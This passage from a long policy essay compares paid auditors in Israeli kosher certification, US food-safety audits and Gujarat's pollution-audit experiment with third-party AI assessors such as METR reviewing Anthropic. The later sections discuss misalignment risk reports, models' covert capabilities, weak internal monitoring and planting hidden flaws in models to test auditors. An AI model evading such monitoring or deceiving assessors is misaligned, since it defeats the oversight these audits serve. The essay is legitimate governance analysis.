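The state may have been right about the procedure. But more than seven months had passed since Stein's order, long enough for a 30-day consultation, and the state's own lawyers said the Rabbinate still had to obey the order.

The court set a hearing for November 2, but parliament repealed the reform before then. The vote was 46 to 41 on the night of July 14 to 15, two weeks after Cohen signed the license. The repeal was part of a wider agreement between the coalition and the strictly Orthodox parties, according to *Knesset restores Chief Rabbinate's monopoly over Kashrut certification* (Popivker, 2026). That agreement also covered arrests of draft evaders and the powers of the attorney general.

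### What the 2026 law does about wages

The new law restores local rabbis' monopoly in their own areas but requires them to follow national standards, at least one regular and one stricter. The law is also supposed to end the financial tie between supervisor and business, according to *Petition to the High Court* (Amar, 2026), a report in the Hebrew news outlet Arutz 7.

According to the institute's account of the bill, every supervisor would become an employee of a religious council, or of the local authority where there is no council. But this would happen only after three things were in place:

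- regulations on the new employment system;
- a collective wage agreement for the supervisors;
- a "closed economic model," which presumably means that fees from businesses have to cover the wages.

Any of these could take years. The wage agreement needs the consent of the supervisors' representatives, and the economic model probably needs the Finance Ministry's. Officials there fear that the change will be expensive but have no precise estimate. If proper contracts and pensions added 20 percent to the cost of supervision, somebody would have to agree to pay another NIS 100 million a year, or about NIS 6,100 for each business.

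Tzohar and two other petitioners have challenged the law. In August the Supreme Court's president, Isaac Amit, combined the cases and gave the respondents until October 20 to file preliminary responses, according to Amar's later report, *President Isaac Amit Orders Kashrut Petitions Joined* (2026). The law was in force by November 18, when Arutz 7's *The Rabbinate's Warnings* (2026) reported that the Chief Rabbinate was warning the public about certificates that the rabbis of two localities had issued outside their areas. The Rabbinate was thus already defending the restored monopoly. As of early December there was no public sign that the regulations or the wage agreement were in place.

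### The case for competition

Supporters of the 2021 reform argue that a business stuck with a bad local rabbi should be able to switch to another certifier. Rabbi David Stav, Tzohar's chairman, responded to the comptroller's report by calling for private competition. He complained that the politicians behind the state system were "refusing to actually eat the food they are responsible for supervising." Some evidence suggests that many shoppers also want more than the state's approval. The institute found that 88 percent of products in food chains carried an additional kosher certificate, so most manufacturers were paying two certifiers.

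Competition might also save money. A 2015 report for the Finance Ministry estimated that keeping food kosher cost NIS 2.8 billion, including NIS 600 million due to the monopoly. *Corruption, Strictly Kosher* (Ilan 2026), an article critical of the repeal, puts the monopoly's cost at NIS 1 billion a year. Both figures should be treated with caution. The ministry's report was a preliminary draft, and even the lower figure is more than the NIS 500 million that all the supervisors' hours now cost. Most of the savings would therefore have to come from elsewhere, such as cheaper imports or fewer duplicate certificates. The Competition Authority did not rely on a particular figure when it opposed the 2026 bill, arguing that the bill would prevent competition in certifying food businesses and make the system less efficient.

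Another argument is religious. Rabbis disagree about many details of kosher law, and a monopoly can force a business or community to pay for supervision that doesn't fit its beliefs. Under the new law, a local rabbi apparently has to certify food that meets the national minimum even if he thinks the minimum is too lax.

### The case for a public monopoly

The Chief Rabbinate also says it wants to protect supervisors from commercial pressure. *The Knesset Repealed the Kashrut Reform* (Fried, 2026) quotes the explanatory notes to the repeal, which give the Rabbinate's view that certification should remain a public service for the sake of transparency, objectivity and accountability. In its view, private certifiers would be exposed to the food industry's heavy financial interests.

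This objection is serious because, under the 2021 reform, the supervisor would have depended on his agency, and the agency would have depended on businesses that could move to a competitor. Any qualifying committee of three rabbis could write a standard, so an owner might also have looked for the most lenient one. The reform's supporters could reply that the standards would be public, so customers could avoid lenient ones. That would help diners who read certificates carefully, but many don't.

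The American record gives some support to each side. Competing agencies have done well in packaged food with the help of vigilant consumers, and Israel has even more of them, since 45 percent of its Jews say they always keep kosher. But many businesses in the Israeli system are restaurants, caterers and shops, where competing American agencies had their scandals.

Critics of the monopoly expect public employment to bring patronage. The institute warns that moving thousands of supervisors into public service could create a pool of political jobs, and Ilan expects the law to entrench Shas's control of the system. Michael Malkieli of Shas, a former minister of religious services, says the law will put the supervisors' employment in order and lower the cost of living. The worry about patronage seems justified by what auditors had already found in the religious councils.

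Comparing the income at risk from being strict (F) with the cost of exposure (L) helps explain why neither solution is clearly better. For a religious council with a monopoly, F is small because a business that dislikes a strict decision can't go elsewhere without giving up its certificate. But L is also small because customers can't leave after a scandal either. Such a council has little financial reason to favor a dishonest owner or to make sure its supervisors come to work. Competition raises both F and L, and it works well only if L rises much more than F.

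The 2017 ruling didn't require a choice between the two models, though supporters of each present theirs as the way to carry it out. Religious councils could have put their supervisors on their own payroll, and private agencies could have done the same. Petach Tikvah had managed something like this without changing who could certify. If the aim was to separate supervisors from owners, the nine years of argument over the monopoly were mostly a distraction.

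### Who loses when an AI auditor's pay isn't settled

Suppose a law lets a government office appoint an auditor at each frontier AI developer, but has the developer pay her until the office writes rules on wages. If the office never wrote those rules, she would continue to depend on the company she audits for her income, as Israeli kosher supervisors depend on the businesses they inspect.

The delay in Israel lasted so long partly because certificates from supervisors on the owners' payroll stayed valid, so neither the Rabbinate nor the restaurants had to hurry. An AI law could create urgency by setting a date after which the regulator rejects any report from an auditor whom the developer pays directly. A developer that needs the report to release a model would then want the new payment system ready on time. The law should also limit extensions, since Israel's minister kept the old system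 going with a series of six-month orders.

It would be much easier to stop auditors from being paid directly by the companies they audit if this were done at the beginning. Israel has to move about 6,000 people to new employers and agree on their wages. There will probably be at most a few hundred AI auditors at first, and a few rich companies could pay their fees into a common fund without much trouble. If a legislature prefers licensed private verifiers, the office that licenses them should not sell audits. Otherwise a new auditor may wait as long as Tzohar did for a competitor's permission.

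## A peanut plant and Gujarat's factories: paid auditors outside kosher food

Israel never carried out its High Court's order, so nobody knows whether its supervisors would have become stricter once restaurants stopped paying them. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where economists changed how pollution auditors were assigned and paid at about half of 473 factories, then compared the auditors' reports with independent measurements. The Peanut Corporation of America is a more notorious case of paid auditing, but the effect of the payment is harder to determine.

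### A "superior" peanut plant

The Peanut Corporation made peanut butter and peanut paste for other food companies at plants in Blakely, Georgia, and Plainview, Texas. In March 2008 AIB International, an inspection company that the Peanut Corporation paid, audited the Blakely plant and rated it "superior." According to Medical Xpress (2009), AIB gave the Plainview plant a "superior" certificate the same year.

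Food Engineering's *There's plenty of blame to go around* describes the Blakely audit as a standard check of manufacturing practices, priced at about $1,000. AIB also sold a more thorough audit for $20,000 to $30,000. The New York Times reported that the auditor was an expert in fresh produce who didn't know that peanuts could easily carry salmonella. The audit didn't require him to test for salmonella.

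Inspectors from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went to Blakely in January 2009, after people in dozens of states fell ill. They found mold, roaches and gaps in the roof. The plant's own tests had detected salmonella about a dozen times in 2007 and 2008, and the company shipped the products anyway, in some cases after a second test came back clean. Its president, Stewart Parnell, insisted as late as January 12 that it had never found salmonella in its products, but e-mails that a House subcommittee published showed that the company knew of positive tests, according to CIDRAP News' *Company officials silent as lawmakers air Salmonella outbreak*.

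The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had counted 691 illnesses by March 19, according to CIDRAP News' *Lawmakers grill food companies over use of tainted ingredients* (2009). Its final count was 714 confirmed cases, and it thought the infection might have contributed to nine deaths. The true number of illnesses was much higher, because most people with salmonella never have a laboratory test. Using CDC projections, the Justice Department later put it at more than 22,000, or about 31 for every confirmed case. In 2015, a court sentenced Parnell to 28 years in prison.

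Representative Bart Stupak, who chaired the subcommittee, blamed an "obvious and inherent conflict of interest." His best evidence was that Nestlé had sent its own auditors to the Peanut Corporation's plants in 2002 and 2006 and refused to buy from the company both times. Stupak said auditors reached completely different conclusions when the Peanut Corporation wasn't paying them.

The comparison is suggestive, but Nestlé's audits differed from AIB's in more than who paid. They took place years earlier, and Nestlé had good reason to look hard because it was deciding whether to put these peanuts in its own products. AIB's president, James Munyon, said in Food Engineering's *AIB claims mass media left out important information* (2009) that another auditor had also given the company a glowing report in 2008. If so, AIB wasn't unusually lenient, but the auditing industry as a whole might have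 been too lenient. *Third-party audits and food safety* (Doering, 2012) reports AIB's explanation that its audit was meant to provide "guidance and education for improvement." Doering, a former head of Canada's food inspection agency, objects that this is a consultant's job, and that a third-party auditor should look for evidence of whether a plant complies.

AIB's auditor may have missed the problem without slanting his verdict to please a client. He had little time, didn't know the product and was dealing with a company that hid its test results. But the payment arrangement could still be partly to blame, because a company that chooses its own auditor also chooses how much auditing to buy. At $100 an hour, $1,000 pays for ten hours, including travel and writing the report, and even an honest auditor is unlikely to find salmonella in that time.

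### Why suppliers bought the cheapest certificate

Food manufacturers and retailers commonly require their suppliers to get a safety certificate from a private auditor, and the supplier pays. In *Oversight in Private Food Safety Auditing* (2014), Lytton and McAllister argue that many suppliers want the cheapest certificate they can get, so auditors have an incentive to audit less rigorously. Some auditors probe less, and some skew their risk assessments in the supplier's favor. Lytton calls the result a "race to the bottom" in Food Safety News' *Kosher Certification*.

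A kosher certifier's client presumably also wants a low price, but a symbol nobody trusts does little to help it sell food. A food-safety certificate usually goes into the buyer's files and never appears on the package. A New York Times review, as summarized by AHCJ, an association of health journalists, found that food companies required audits partly to minimize their own liability. A buyer with that aim may care more about having the certificate than about how the auditor arrived at it. Shoppers can't compare auditors they have never heard of, so an auditor gains little by being known as strict.

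The other pressures on kosher agencies are also weaker here. Even careful shoppers can't detect salmonella by reading a label. Kosher agencies have a stake in one another's accuracy and check one another's work, but the manufacturers who bought from the Peanut Corporation relied on audits by firms that had no such stake. A buyer can do the checking itself, as Nestlé did. Nestlé had a famous brand to protect and enough money to send its own people, but many of the Peanut Corporation's customers were much smaller.

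People who get sick seldom learn which plant was responsible. Robert LaBudde, a consultant to food companies, told the Times that getting caught was "rare, like a meteor strike." Suppose a client will pay $1,000 a year for ten years, and the chance that anyone traces an outbreak to a careless audit is one in a thousand. By the earlier calculation, honesty would pay only if exposure cost the auditor more than $10 million. *Exposing Private Third-Party Food Safety Auditors to Civil Liability for Negligence*, an article in the European Review of Private Law, suggests raising that cost by letting injured people sue the auditor.

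The problem continued after the Peanut Corporation's outbreak. In 2011 an auditor rated Jensen Farms, a Colorado cantaloupe grower, "superior" a few weeks before a listeria outbreak that killed at least 25 people. According to CIDRAP News' *Auditor gave cantaloupe farm high marks before Listeria outbreak* (2012), the auditor checked the farm only against basic industry standards, not the FDA's guidance on produce. The farm had also bought a piece of used equipment partly on the auditor's advice, which gave the auditor another reason not to find fault with it. The FDA later named that equipment as a probable factor in the outbreak.

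### Gujarat's pollution auditors

Gujarat has required audits of its dirtier factories since 1996. Farmers had gone to court over industrial waste in an irrigation canal, and the state's High Court ordered the factories to submit yearly reports from outside auditors. Each factory chose and paid its auditor, who was supposed to visit in three seasons each year, measure air and water pollution, and send the results to the factory and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

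The court set rules to keep the auditors honest. Audit teams needed qualified members and a new certificate every two years. No team could audit more than 15 factories a year, and no firm could audit the same factory more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed false reports could lose its certificate. But a factory that had to change auditors could pick another lenient one, and the board trusted the reports so little that it hardly reviewed them, so the chance of exposure was presumably close to zero. If an honest report would lose an auditor one of 15 equal clients and exposure would lose it all of them, it has a financial reason to be honest only when the chance of exposure exceeds about 7 percent.

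Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, or $480 at the time. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type, cost the auditor roughly 40,000 rupees. The average fee was too low to cover this, and Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, infer that auditors often didn't take all the measurements.

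### The experiment

The economists worked with the board in Ahmedabad and Surat, Gujarat's two largest cities. By lottery they put 233 plants under a new system for 2009 and 2010, and left the other 240 to hire auditors as before. The new system had four parts:

- **Random assignment.** The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to accept it.
- **A fixed fee from a central pool.** The auditor received 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. The plant paid nothing, because the researchers had raised the money.
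- **Back-checks.** Staff from independent engineering colleges went back, unannounced, to measure a random 20 percent of the readings again. Half of these visits took place within ten days of the audit.
- **Pay for accuracy, in the second year only.** The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 and the quarter above them 40,000, so the average stayed at 45,000.

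Late in the second year the colleges also took measurements at some of the ordinary plants, without using them to reward or punish anyone. This allowed the economists to see how much auditors were misreporting under each system. The gap was especially clear for suspended particulates, the soot and dust in factory smoke:

| Readings for particulates | Auditors reported | Back-checks found |
|---|---|---|
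| Ordinary system: just under the legal limit | 73% | 19% |
| Ordinary system: over the limit | 7% | 59% |
| New system: just under the legal limit | 39% | 14% |

"Just under" means between 75 and 100 percent of the limit. If the factories had been aiming for that range, the back-checks would have bunched there too, but they didn't. The auditors were making up numbers that looked legal without looking suspiciously good.

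Across all the pollutants, about 56 percent of the back-check readings at ordinary plants were legal, but auditors reported about 84 percent as legal. Of every hundred readings, then, about 29 were false passes. The new system cut that to about five, a reduction of roughly 80 percent. In other words, auditors had been hiding around two-thirds of the violations, and under the new system they hid around one in seven. (This assumes that they seldom reported a clean reading as dirty.)

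Auditors' incentives evidently mattered a great deal, because the same firms told the truth at some factories and made up numbers at others. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, which let the economists compare each firm with itself. A firm's reading was 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at a plant under the new system than at an ordinary one, a difference that can't be explained by the new system attracting more honest firms.

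### What happened to the pollution

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower under the new system. Nearly all the improvement was in water pollution, which fell by 0.30 standard deviations. The change in air pollution was small and statistically insignificant.

J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research network that ran the project, puts the drop in "air and water pollutants" at 28 percent. That is a little generous, given the result for air. The average also depends heavily on a few ordinary plants with extremely high readings. When the economists capped the top 1 percent of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they had good reasons to think the extreme readings were real.

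The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed. The plants that cleaned up were mostly very dirty ones, and many of those stayed over the limit. The board's penalties probably explain this. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in more than 70 percent of its actions on readings above ten times the limit, but in less than 10 percent of its actions on readings under one and a half times the limit. More accurate audits reduced pollution only where the regulator was likely to punish it.

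### How much was due to the payment?

The economists introduced random assignment, the fixed fee and the back-checks together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the 80 percent reduction. They had too few plants to test each part separately, and they argue that some parts wouldn't work alone. An auditor who is paid more but never checked can go on inventing numbers. If he is checked but still depends on the factory for next year's contract, he has a reason to be as lenient as he can get away with. Random assignment won't help much either if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking the measurements.

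The evidence about individual parts of the new system is weaker than the main result, because it comes from comparisons that weren't randomized. When auditors began to be paid for accuracy in 2010, the pollution they reported at plants under the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the ordinary plants, interrupting a steady decline. Back-checks may also have had their own effect, since auditors who had just had an unexpected back-check at one ordinary plant became more accurate at others.

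Later evidence from other industries suggests that it does matter who pays. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) studied nearly 17,000 audits of working conditions at suppliers' factories. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when they had audited the factory before, and when the audit team had less experience or training. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may have better conditions to begin with, or differ in other ways, so this isn't proof either. But it is consistent with the peanut case, where the customer's auditors were tougher than the supplier's.

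Ending the factory's control over the auditors' fee was probably necessary in Gujarat, since a factory that controls the fee can usually get around the other safeguards. There is much less reason to think that this change alone would have been enough.

### What Gujarat kept

The board's leaders approved the new system in 2012, but they needed the High Court's permission to change a scheme the court had created, which they got in 2015. Since then, software has assigned the auditors at random, and the factories pay a fixed fee. Gujarat still assigned auditors this way for 2020–21, according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020).

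The board didn't keep the back-checks. *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment, reports that officials were still reviewing the audits on paper and had sent nobody to repeat the measurements. A former official said the board had adopted only the "practicable" suggestions. 3ie suspects that a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors, got in the way.

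This omission is serious because random assignment removes an auditor's reason to please the factory without giving him a reason to do the work. If his fee is the same either way, he saves money by inventing numbers instead of measuring. No published study seems to have measured whether auditors in Gujarat are still as honest as they were in 2010, so the 80 percent figure shouldn't be taken to describe the system today.

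Officials in Odisha and Andhra Pradesh studied Gujarat's system but didn't adopt it, and in 2019 they were still letting factories certify themselves. In August 2025 the Ministry of Environment, Forest and Climate Change (2025) issued national rules for environmental auditors. The rules require random assignment, ban gifts, and forbid auditors to check a project whose environmental impact assessment they wrote, but leave fees to later guidelines. Mongabay India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) points out that the rules don't mention the conflict of interest that can arise from how auditors are paid. Another clause lets auditors take on work "upon assignment by the project proponent," meaning the company, and it isn't clear how this fits with random assignment. The environment minister said in June 2026 that a complete process was in place,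 according to *Third-Party Audits Mandated to Curb Illegal Mining* (2026). If the guidelines let companies negotiate fees with their assigned auditors, some of the old conflict of interest could return.

### A central pool for AI audits

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed audits in fields from finance to nursing homes and concluded that AI auditors need to be chosen and paid independently. A central pool like Gujarat's could make that possible. It would need a levy on developers, a body to assign the auditors, and some way to check whether their audits were right.

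The levy is the easiest part. If a good audit of one frontier AI developer costs $5 million, and the pool repeats a fifth of the work as a back-check at the same rate, five developers would each pay $6 million a year, or $30 million in total. Each would owe the money whatever the auditors found. An insurer that would have to cover the damage from an AI accident is another possible payer. The body that runs the pool should base the levy on the cost of the work rather than negotiate it with the developers. In Gujarat, the market price covered only about 60 percent of the cost of a proper audit, which gave auditors a reason to skip measurements, and an underfunded pool would do the same.

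Random assignment is harder with so few companies. More than thirty audit firms took part in Gujarat each year. If only three firms are able to audit a frontier developer, and the developer may reject two of them on security grounds, it can effectively choose its auditor. The developer should have to prove any objection to the assigning body, which could also help new firms to qualify. Even a draw among three firms would help, because a firm with a one-in-three chance of getting the next contract, whatever it reports now, loses no future fees by reporting a harsh finding. The draw wouldn't stop individual auditors from hoping for a job at the developer, so the body would also need a rule about how soon they could take one.

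The assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer terms when an auditor needs a lot of time to learn about the client, as in financial auditing, and an AI company is surely at least as complicated as a set of accounts. But an auditor who stays for years may grow friendly with the people she is checking.

The back-check is the hardest part to apply to AI. Gujarat's auditors measured things like the amount of soot in a chimney, and a second team with the same equipment could measure it again ten days later. A second team could check some claims about AI in a similar way, by recounting the computing power used in a training run or repeating a fixed set of tests on a saved copy of the model. The saved copy is important because the developer may have changed the current version since the audit. Other claims, such as that a model would never deceive its users,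 have no agreed measurement to repeat.

With only five developers, the pool should back-check part of every audit instead of repeating one whole audit a year. Suppose an audit contains 100 findings that a second team can check, and the team picks 20 at random. If the auditor made up one finding, the team has a 20 percent chance of catching it. If she made up five, the chance of catching at least one is about 68 percent, and with ten it is about 90 percent. These odds are high enough to deter an auditor who would lose her place in the pool, provided the second team can tell an invented finding from an honest mistake.

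Paying for accuracy is riskier in AI audits than in Gujarat. If the pool gives a bonus to auditors whose results match the second team's, both teams may stick to the same standard tests and miss the same problems. Planting problems might be a better way to test auditors. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical proposal by the economist David Rahman in which the person who hires an inspector secretly changes something and waits to see whether the inspector reports it. The assigning body could arrange for a developer to leave one training run out of its records, or to give the auditor a model with a hidden flaw, without the auditor knowing which year to expect it. The body would then know the right answer even where nobody can measure the real risk, but it would only be testing whether auditors can find the kinds of problems that somebody has thought to plant.

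## Anthropic and METR: how AI assessors are hired and paid

No common pool assigns assessors to AI developers. Each developer chooses which assessors to give access to, under an agreement it can decline to renew. METR, a California nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, works with several developers on these terms and takes no fee from any of them. Its reviews of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, are therefore useful for studying pressures on assessors other than the fee.

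### The review of October 20

In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing goals their developer didn't intend. Anthropic engaged METR to review this part of the report. METR published the result on October 20 as *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026).

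Anthropic's argument has several layers. It claims that its models probably lack strong covert capabilities, the skills they would need to do serious harm unnoticed. It also considers it very unlikely that training has produced severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody knows about. Finally, it expects its monitoring and other safeguards to limit the damage from a misaligned model, though for the most hidden and pervasive kind it calls this only "somewhat likely." (Anthropic also had Claude review the assessment, which is hardly an outside opinion.)

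Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk was low as of July 2026. This was their best guess, based mainly on the models' limited capabilities rather than on the safeguards or the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment."

The assessors' reason for agreeing matters as much as their verdict. If Anthropic's models are safe mainly because they aren't capable enough to do great harm, the finding won't cover a more capable model, and the company will need a different reason to call that one safe.

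METR read only the full internal version of the risk report, and it describes its review as "relatively lightweight." The review was closer to a kosher agency's office staff checking a list of ingredients than to a plant visit. Even so, examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version led METR to judge the company's monitoring weaker than the public evidence suggested. Much of this monitoring is automated review, after the fact, of what the models did inside the company. Readers of the public version still can't check whether METR interpreted the missing examples correctly.

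Anthropic had the right to redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes in response to Anthropic's comments but says its conclusions stayed the same.

### Criticism under a veto

The review is decent evidence that an assessor can criticize the company that gives it access, even when that company could block publication of the criticism. METR had already been reviewing Anthropic's risk reports since a pilot in October 2025. In March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic sent it a revised version and METR planned a second review. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic hadn't adequately supported its conclusion about the risks of automated AI research, and it expected the company to change the public report. Anthropic responded to a year of these reviews by giving METR more access.

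This record is limited evidence for two reasons. First, METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion each time it mattered most, and nothing it wrote in October blocked a product. A review in which METR rated the risk high just before a profitable release would be a much harder test. Second, the veto makes the published reviews a selected sample. If a company blocked one review in five, the other four could all truthfully include a statement that nobody had redacted anything.

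The terms have varied a lot within one year:

| METR's work in 2026 | What the company could do to the text | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot at four companies, February to March | Redact, but not block | Made no important redactions beyond those METR noted |
| Review of October 20 | Redact or block | Made no redactions |
| Assessment of November 5 | Redact non-public information | Redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

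The first row comes from METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Some of METR's earlier agreements had required a company to approve the work before it was published.

The last row reflects a new arrangement. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access." According to *Anthropic Gives Six People at METR Employee-Like Access* (Akinai, 2026), a report on a Japanese news site, the team's six members can use nearly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. They have company hardware and desks, and Anthropic can't veto their risk analyses.

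Anthropic and METR's first big result was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely state its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the best evidence, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. The agreement allowed METR to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. METR also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

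Deeper access will usually lead to more redactions, because an assessor who has worked inside the company knows more of its secrets than one who has read only one document. The smaller amount Anthropic redacted under the October terms in the table therefore doesn't show that those terms were better. When more is redacted, the public has to rely on METR's reputation, much as a shopper relies on a kosher symbol without seeing the factory's invoices.

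METR disagreed with Anthropic again in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), also from November 5. It accepted that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

### Donations, free tokens and fees

METR says on its website that it is funded by donations and has never accepted funding from AI companies. Its supporters include foundations, individuals and the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. It does use "significant free tokens" from developers, who normally charge for the use of a model by the token, a small unit of text.

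METR has also stopped taking donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies, a stricter policy than it had before. Beth Barnes, METR's founder and one of the October reviewers, once wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that METR was open to such gifts if they didn't come from senior decision-makers and made up less than half of its funding. Under that policy, employees of the companies METR assessed could in principle have given nearly half of its budget.

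The free tokens are harder to classify. An assessor has to run a model to test it, and it would be odd to make METR pay for that. But METR also uses the tokens for its general research and engineering, which is more like accepting a gift. Star-K's rules for kosher certifiers would allow little more than a cheap lunch during the inspection. To use invented numbers, if the tokens for general work would cost METR $3 million a year and its budget is $30 million, developers would be covering the equivalent of 10 percent of its budget, a share at which auditors in other fields start to worry about depending on a client. METR could settle the matter by publishing the real numbers, or by paying for any tokens it doesn't need for an assessment.

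Schellman, a cybersecurity assessment firm, charges for accredited certification. In January 2025 it certified Anthropic under ISO 42001, an international standard for how organizations manage AI. The developer chooses and pays the certifier, just as a food company chooses and pays its kosher certifier. An accreditation body checks Schellman's work, but nobody does this for METR. Schellman also has many clients outside AI, so losing one developer would probably hurt it less than losing access would hurt METR.

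An ISO 42001 certificate covers much less. It confirms that a company has suitable policies and procedures for managing AI, not that its latest model is unlikely to deceive anyone. A company could hold the certificate and still deserve everything METR wrote in October. In the Fortune opinion piece *Schellman CEO* (Desai, 2026), the firm's chief executive argues that a recent White House agreement on AI has a giant loophole, under the heading "Who audits the AI auditors?" The question is fair, though her company sells services that would partly address it.

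### The developer can decline next time

Refusing fees doesn't make METR independent of the companies it assesses. Brundage and colleagues warned in January that developers take part in assessments voluntarily and strongly influence the terms. An assessor who wants to see the next model has a reason to avoid findings that might annoy the company. Companies may also be reluctant to reveal problems to an assessor whose report could end up in the news.

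In the earlier calculation, METR stands to lose future access instead of future fees. It worked with four companies in its pilot, so losing one would reduce the number of companies it can examine by a quarter, and that company might be the one with the most dangerous model.

This pressure can affect even people who don't care about money. A devout kosher supervisor has a clear reason to report a breach, but a conscientious AI assessor may believe that the world is safer with her inside the company. She can then persuade herself that softening one sentence of her report is justified if it lets her stay another year.

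A developer can make an assessor's job harder without dismissing her. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) cites reports that developers have limited evaluators' access to details of their models and demanded very short deadlines. It concludes that evaluation depends on the goodwill of a few valuable companies.

A kosher agency has more power over the companies it certifies than an AI assessor has over developers. A yogurt maker that loses the Orthodox Union's symbol may also lose customers. If METR stopped working with Anthropic, Claude would stay on sale, and most of its users have probably never heard of METR. AI companies can also withhold something the assessor needs.

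METR has some power because Anthropic has publicly promised independent assessment and a public resignation would be embarrassing. Anthropic also signed the White House agreement, in which developers pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but that pledge doesn't require it to keep METR. Anthropic is already working with SecureBio, a nonprofit that assesses biological risks, and with the consulting firm Accenture, and it has talked to the AI company Hugging Face. Several assessors with different skills will probably notice more than one would, but each becomes easier to replace. Similarly, New York's butchers stopped paying Rabbi Joseph once they could get cheaper supervision from his rivals.

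*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) flatly concludes that it isn't. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded assessors to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges objects that METR has too few people, isn't meaningfully independent, and has only authority that Anthropic can take away. The last point is right, and the comparison with banks is misleading because a bank can't tell its supervisor to leave. But the paper's conclusion goes too far, because METR has told the public, based on private evidence, that Anthropic's monitoring is weaker than it looked.

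A fixed term would be an easy improvement. If Anthropic granted METR access for two years and had to publish its reasons for ending the arrangement early, METR could write a harsh review in the first month without worrying about losing access in the next, though it would still have to think about renewal at the end of the term.

### What AEF-1 requires

METR, Transluce and six other organizations founded the AI Evaluator Forum in December 2025 to agree on common standards. According to Transluce's *Governance* page, the forum released its first standard, *AEF-1: Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, on December 4.

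According to Brundage and colleagues, an evaluator's payment may not depend on its findings under AEF-1. The evaluator must disclose potential conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the company. It should also choose its own methods and decide what counts as passing, instead of merely confirming the company's preferred tests.

The payment rule, like equal pay for medieval slaughterers, doesn't by itself stop the company from hiring a more lenient assessor next year. Brundage and colleagues make this point themselves and apply it to access too.

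The forum went further in an open letter published on September 18, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). It wants evaluators to have full editorial control and to be open about their access and terms. It also wants developers not to own or govern their evaluators, or do other significant business with them. Anthropic's veto over METR's October review was incompatible with full editorial control, although the two had agreed on those terms before Anthropic announced its new policy. The November terms came closer, but they still let Anthropic remove most of the best evidence, which gave it a lot of control over what readers learn.

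*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) sharply criticizes AEF-1. Bak-Coleman imagines a man who helps to found an AI company, gives his shares to his sister, and leaves to start an evaluation organization with money from a charity belonging to the company's investor. While he is evaluating his old company, his sister offers him a job there at four times his salary, with new shares, and he writes a favorable evaluation.

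In Bak-Coleman's reading, the standard would miss much of this. Its employment check doesn't cover recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers, and it is lax about family, friends and colleagues. Evaluators must disclose if a competitor owns them, but the standard doesn't clearly forbid a competitor from controlling them. Donors can have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. The standard also can't stop a company from using future access as leverage.

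Most of these gaps look easy to close. For example, a rule could require an evaluator who gets a job offer from the company during an assessment to report it and step aside. Access is the exception, because the company grants it, and a standard that evaluators write for themselves can't bind the company.

METR's ban on gifts from current employees, as worded, doesn't cover a former chief executive's foundation. METR's supporters include Schmidt Sciences, whose co-founder Eric Schmidt used to run Google and made his fortune there, and Google was one of the four companies in METR's pilot. There's no sign that the money affected METR's findings. Donors can also create pressure to overstate risk, because many who support this field worry about AI catastrophes and an assessor might feel that alarming results would please them. It is therefore somewhat reassuring that METR keeps reporting that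 the risk is low.

### Jobs, shares and friends

People who can assess a frontier model could usually also get a job building one. Barnes, who worked at OpenAI before she founded METR, has complained that "skyrocketing" pay at AI companies makes it hard for METR to recruit. The pay gap also means that an assessor may be examining her next employer, which matters even if she has no offer and only expects to apply one day.

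*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) gives examples of people moving between organizations in the field. Page Hedley, the chief executive of Guidelight, was once OpenAI's policy and ethics advisor and later ran the AI program at Longview Philanthropy, whose pooled funds support METR. Rajiv Dattani, a METR board member and its former chief operating officer, had been a founding advisor at Transluce.

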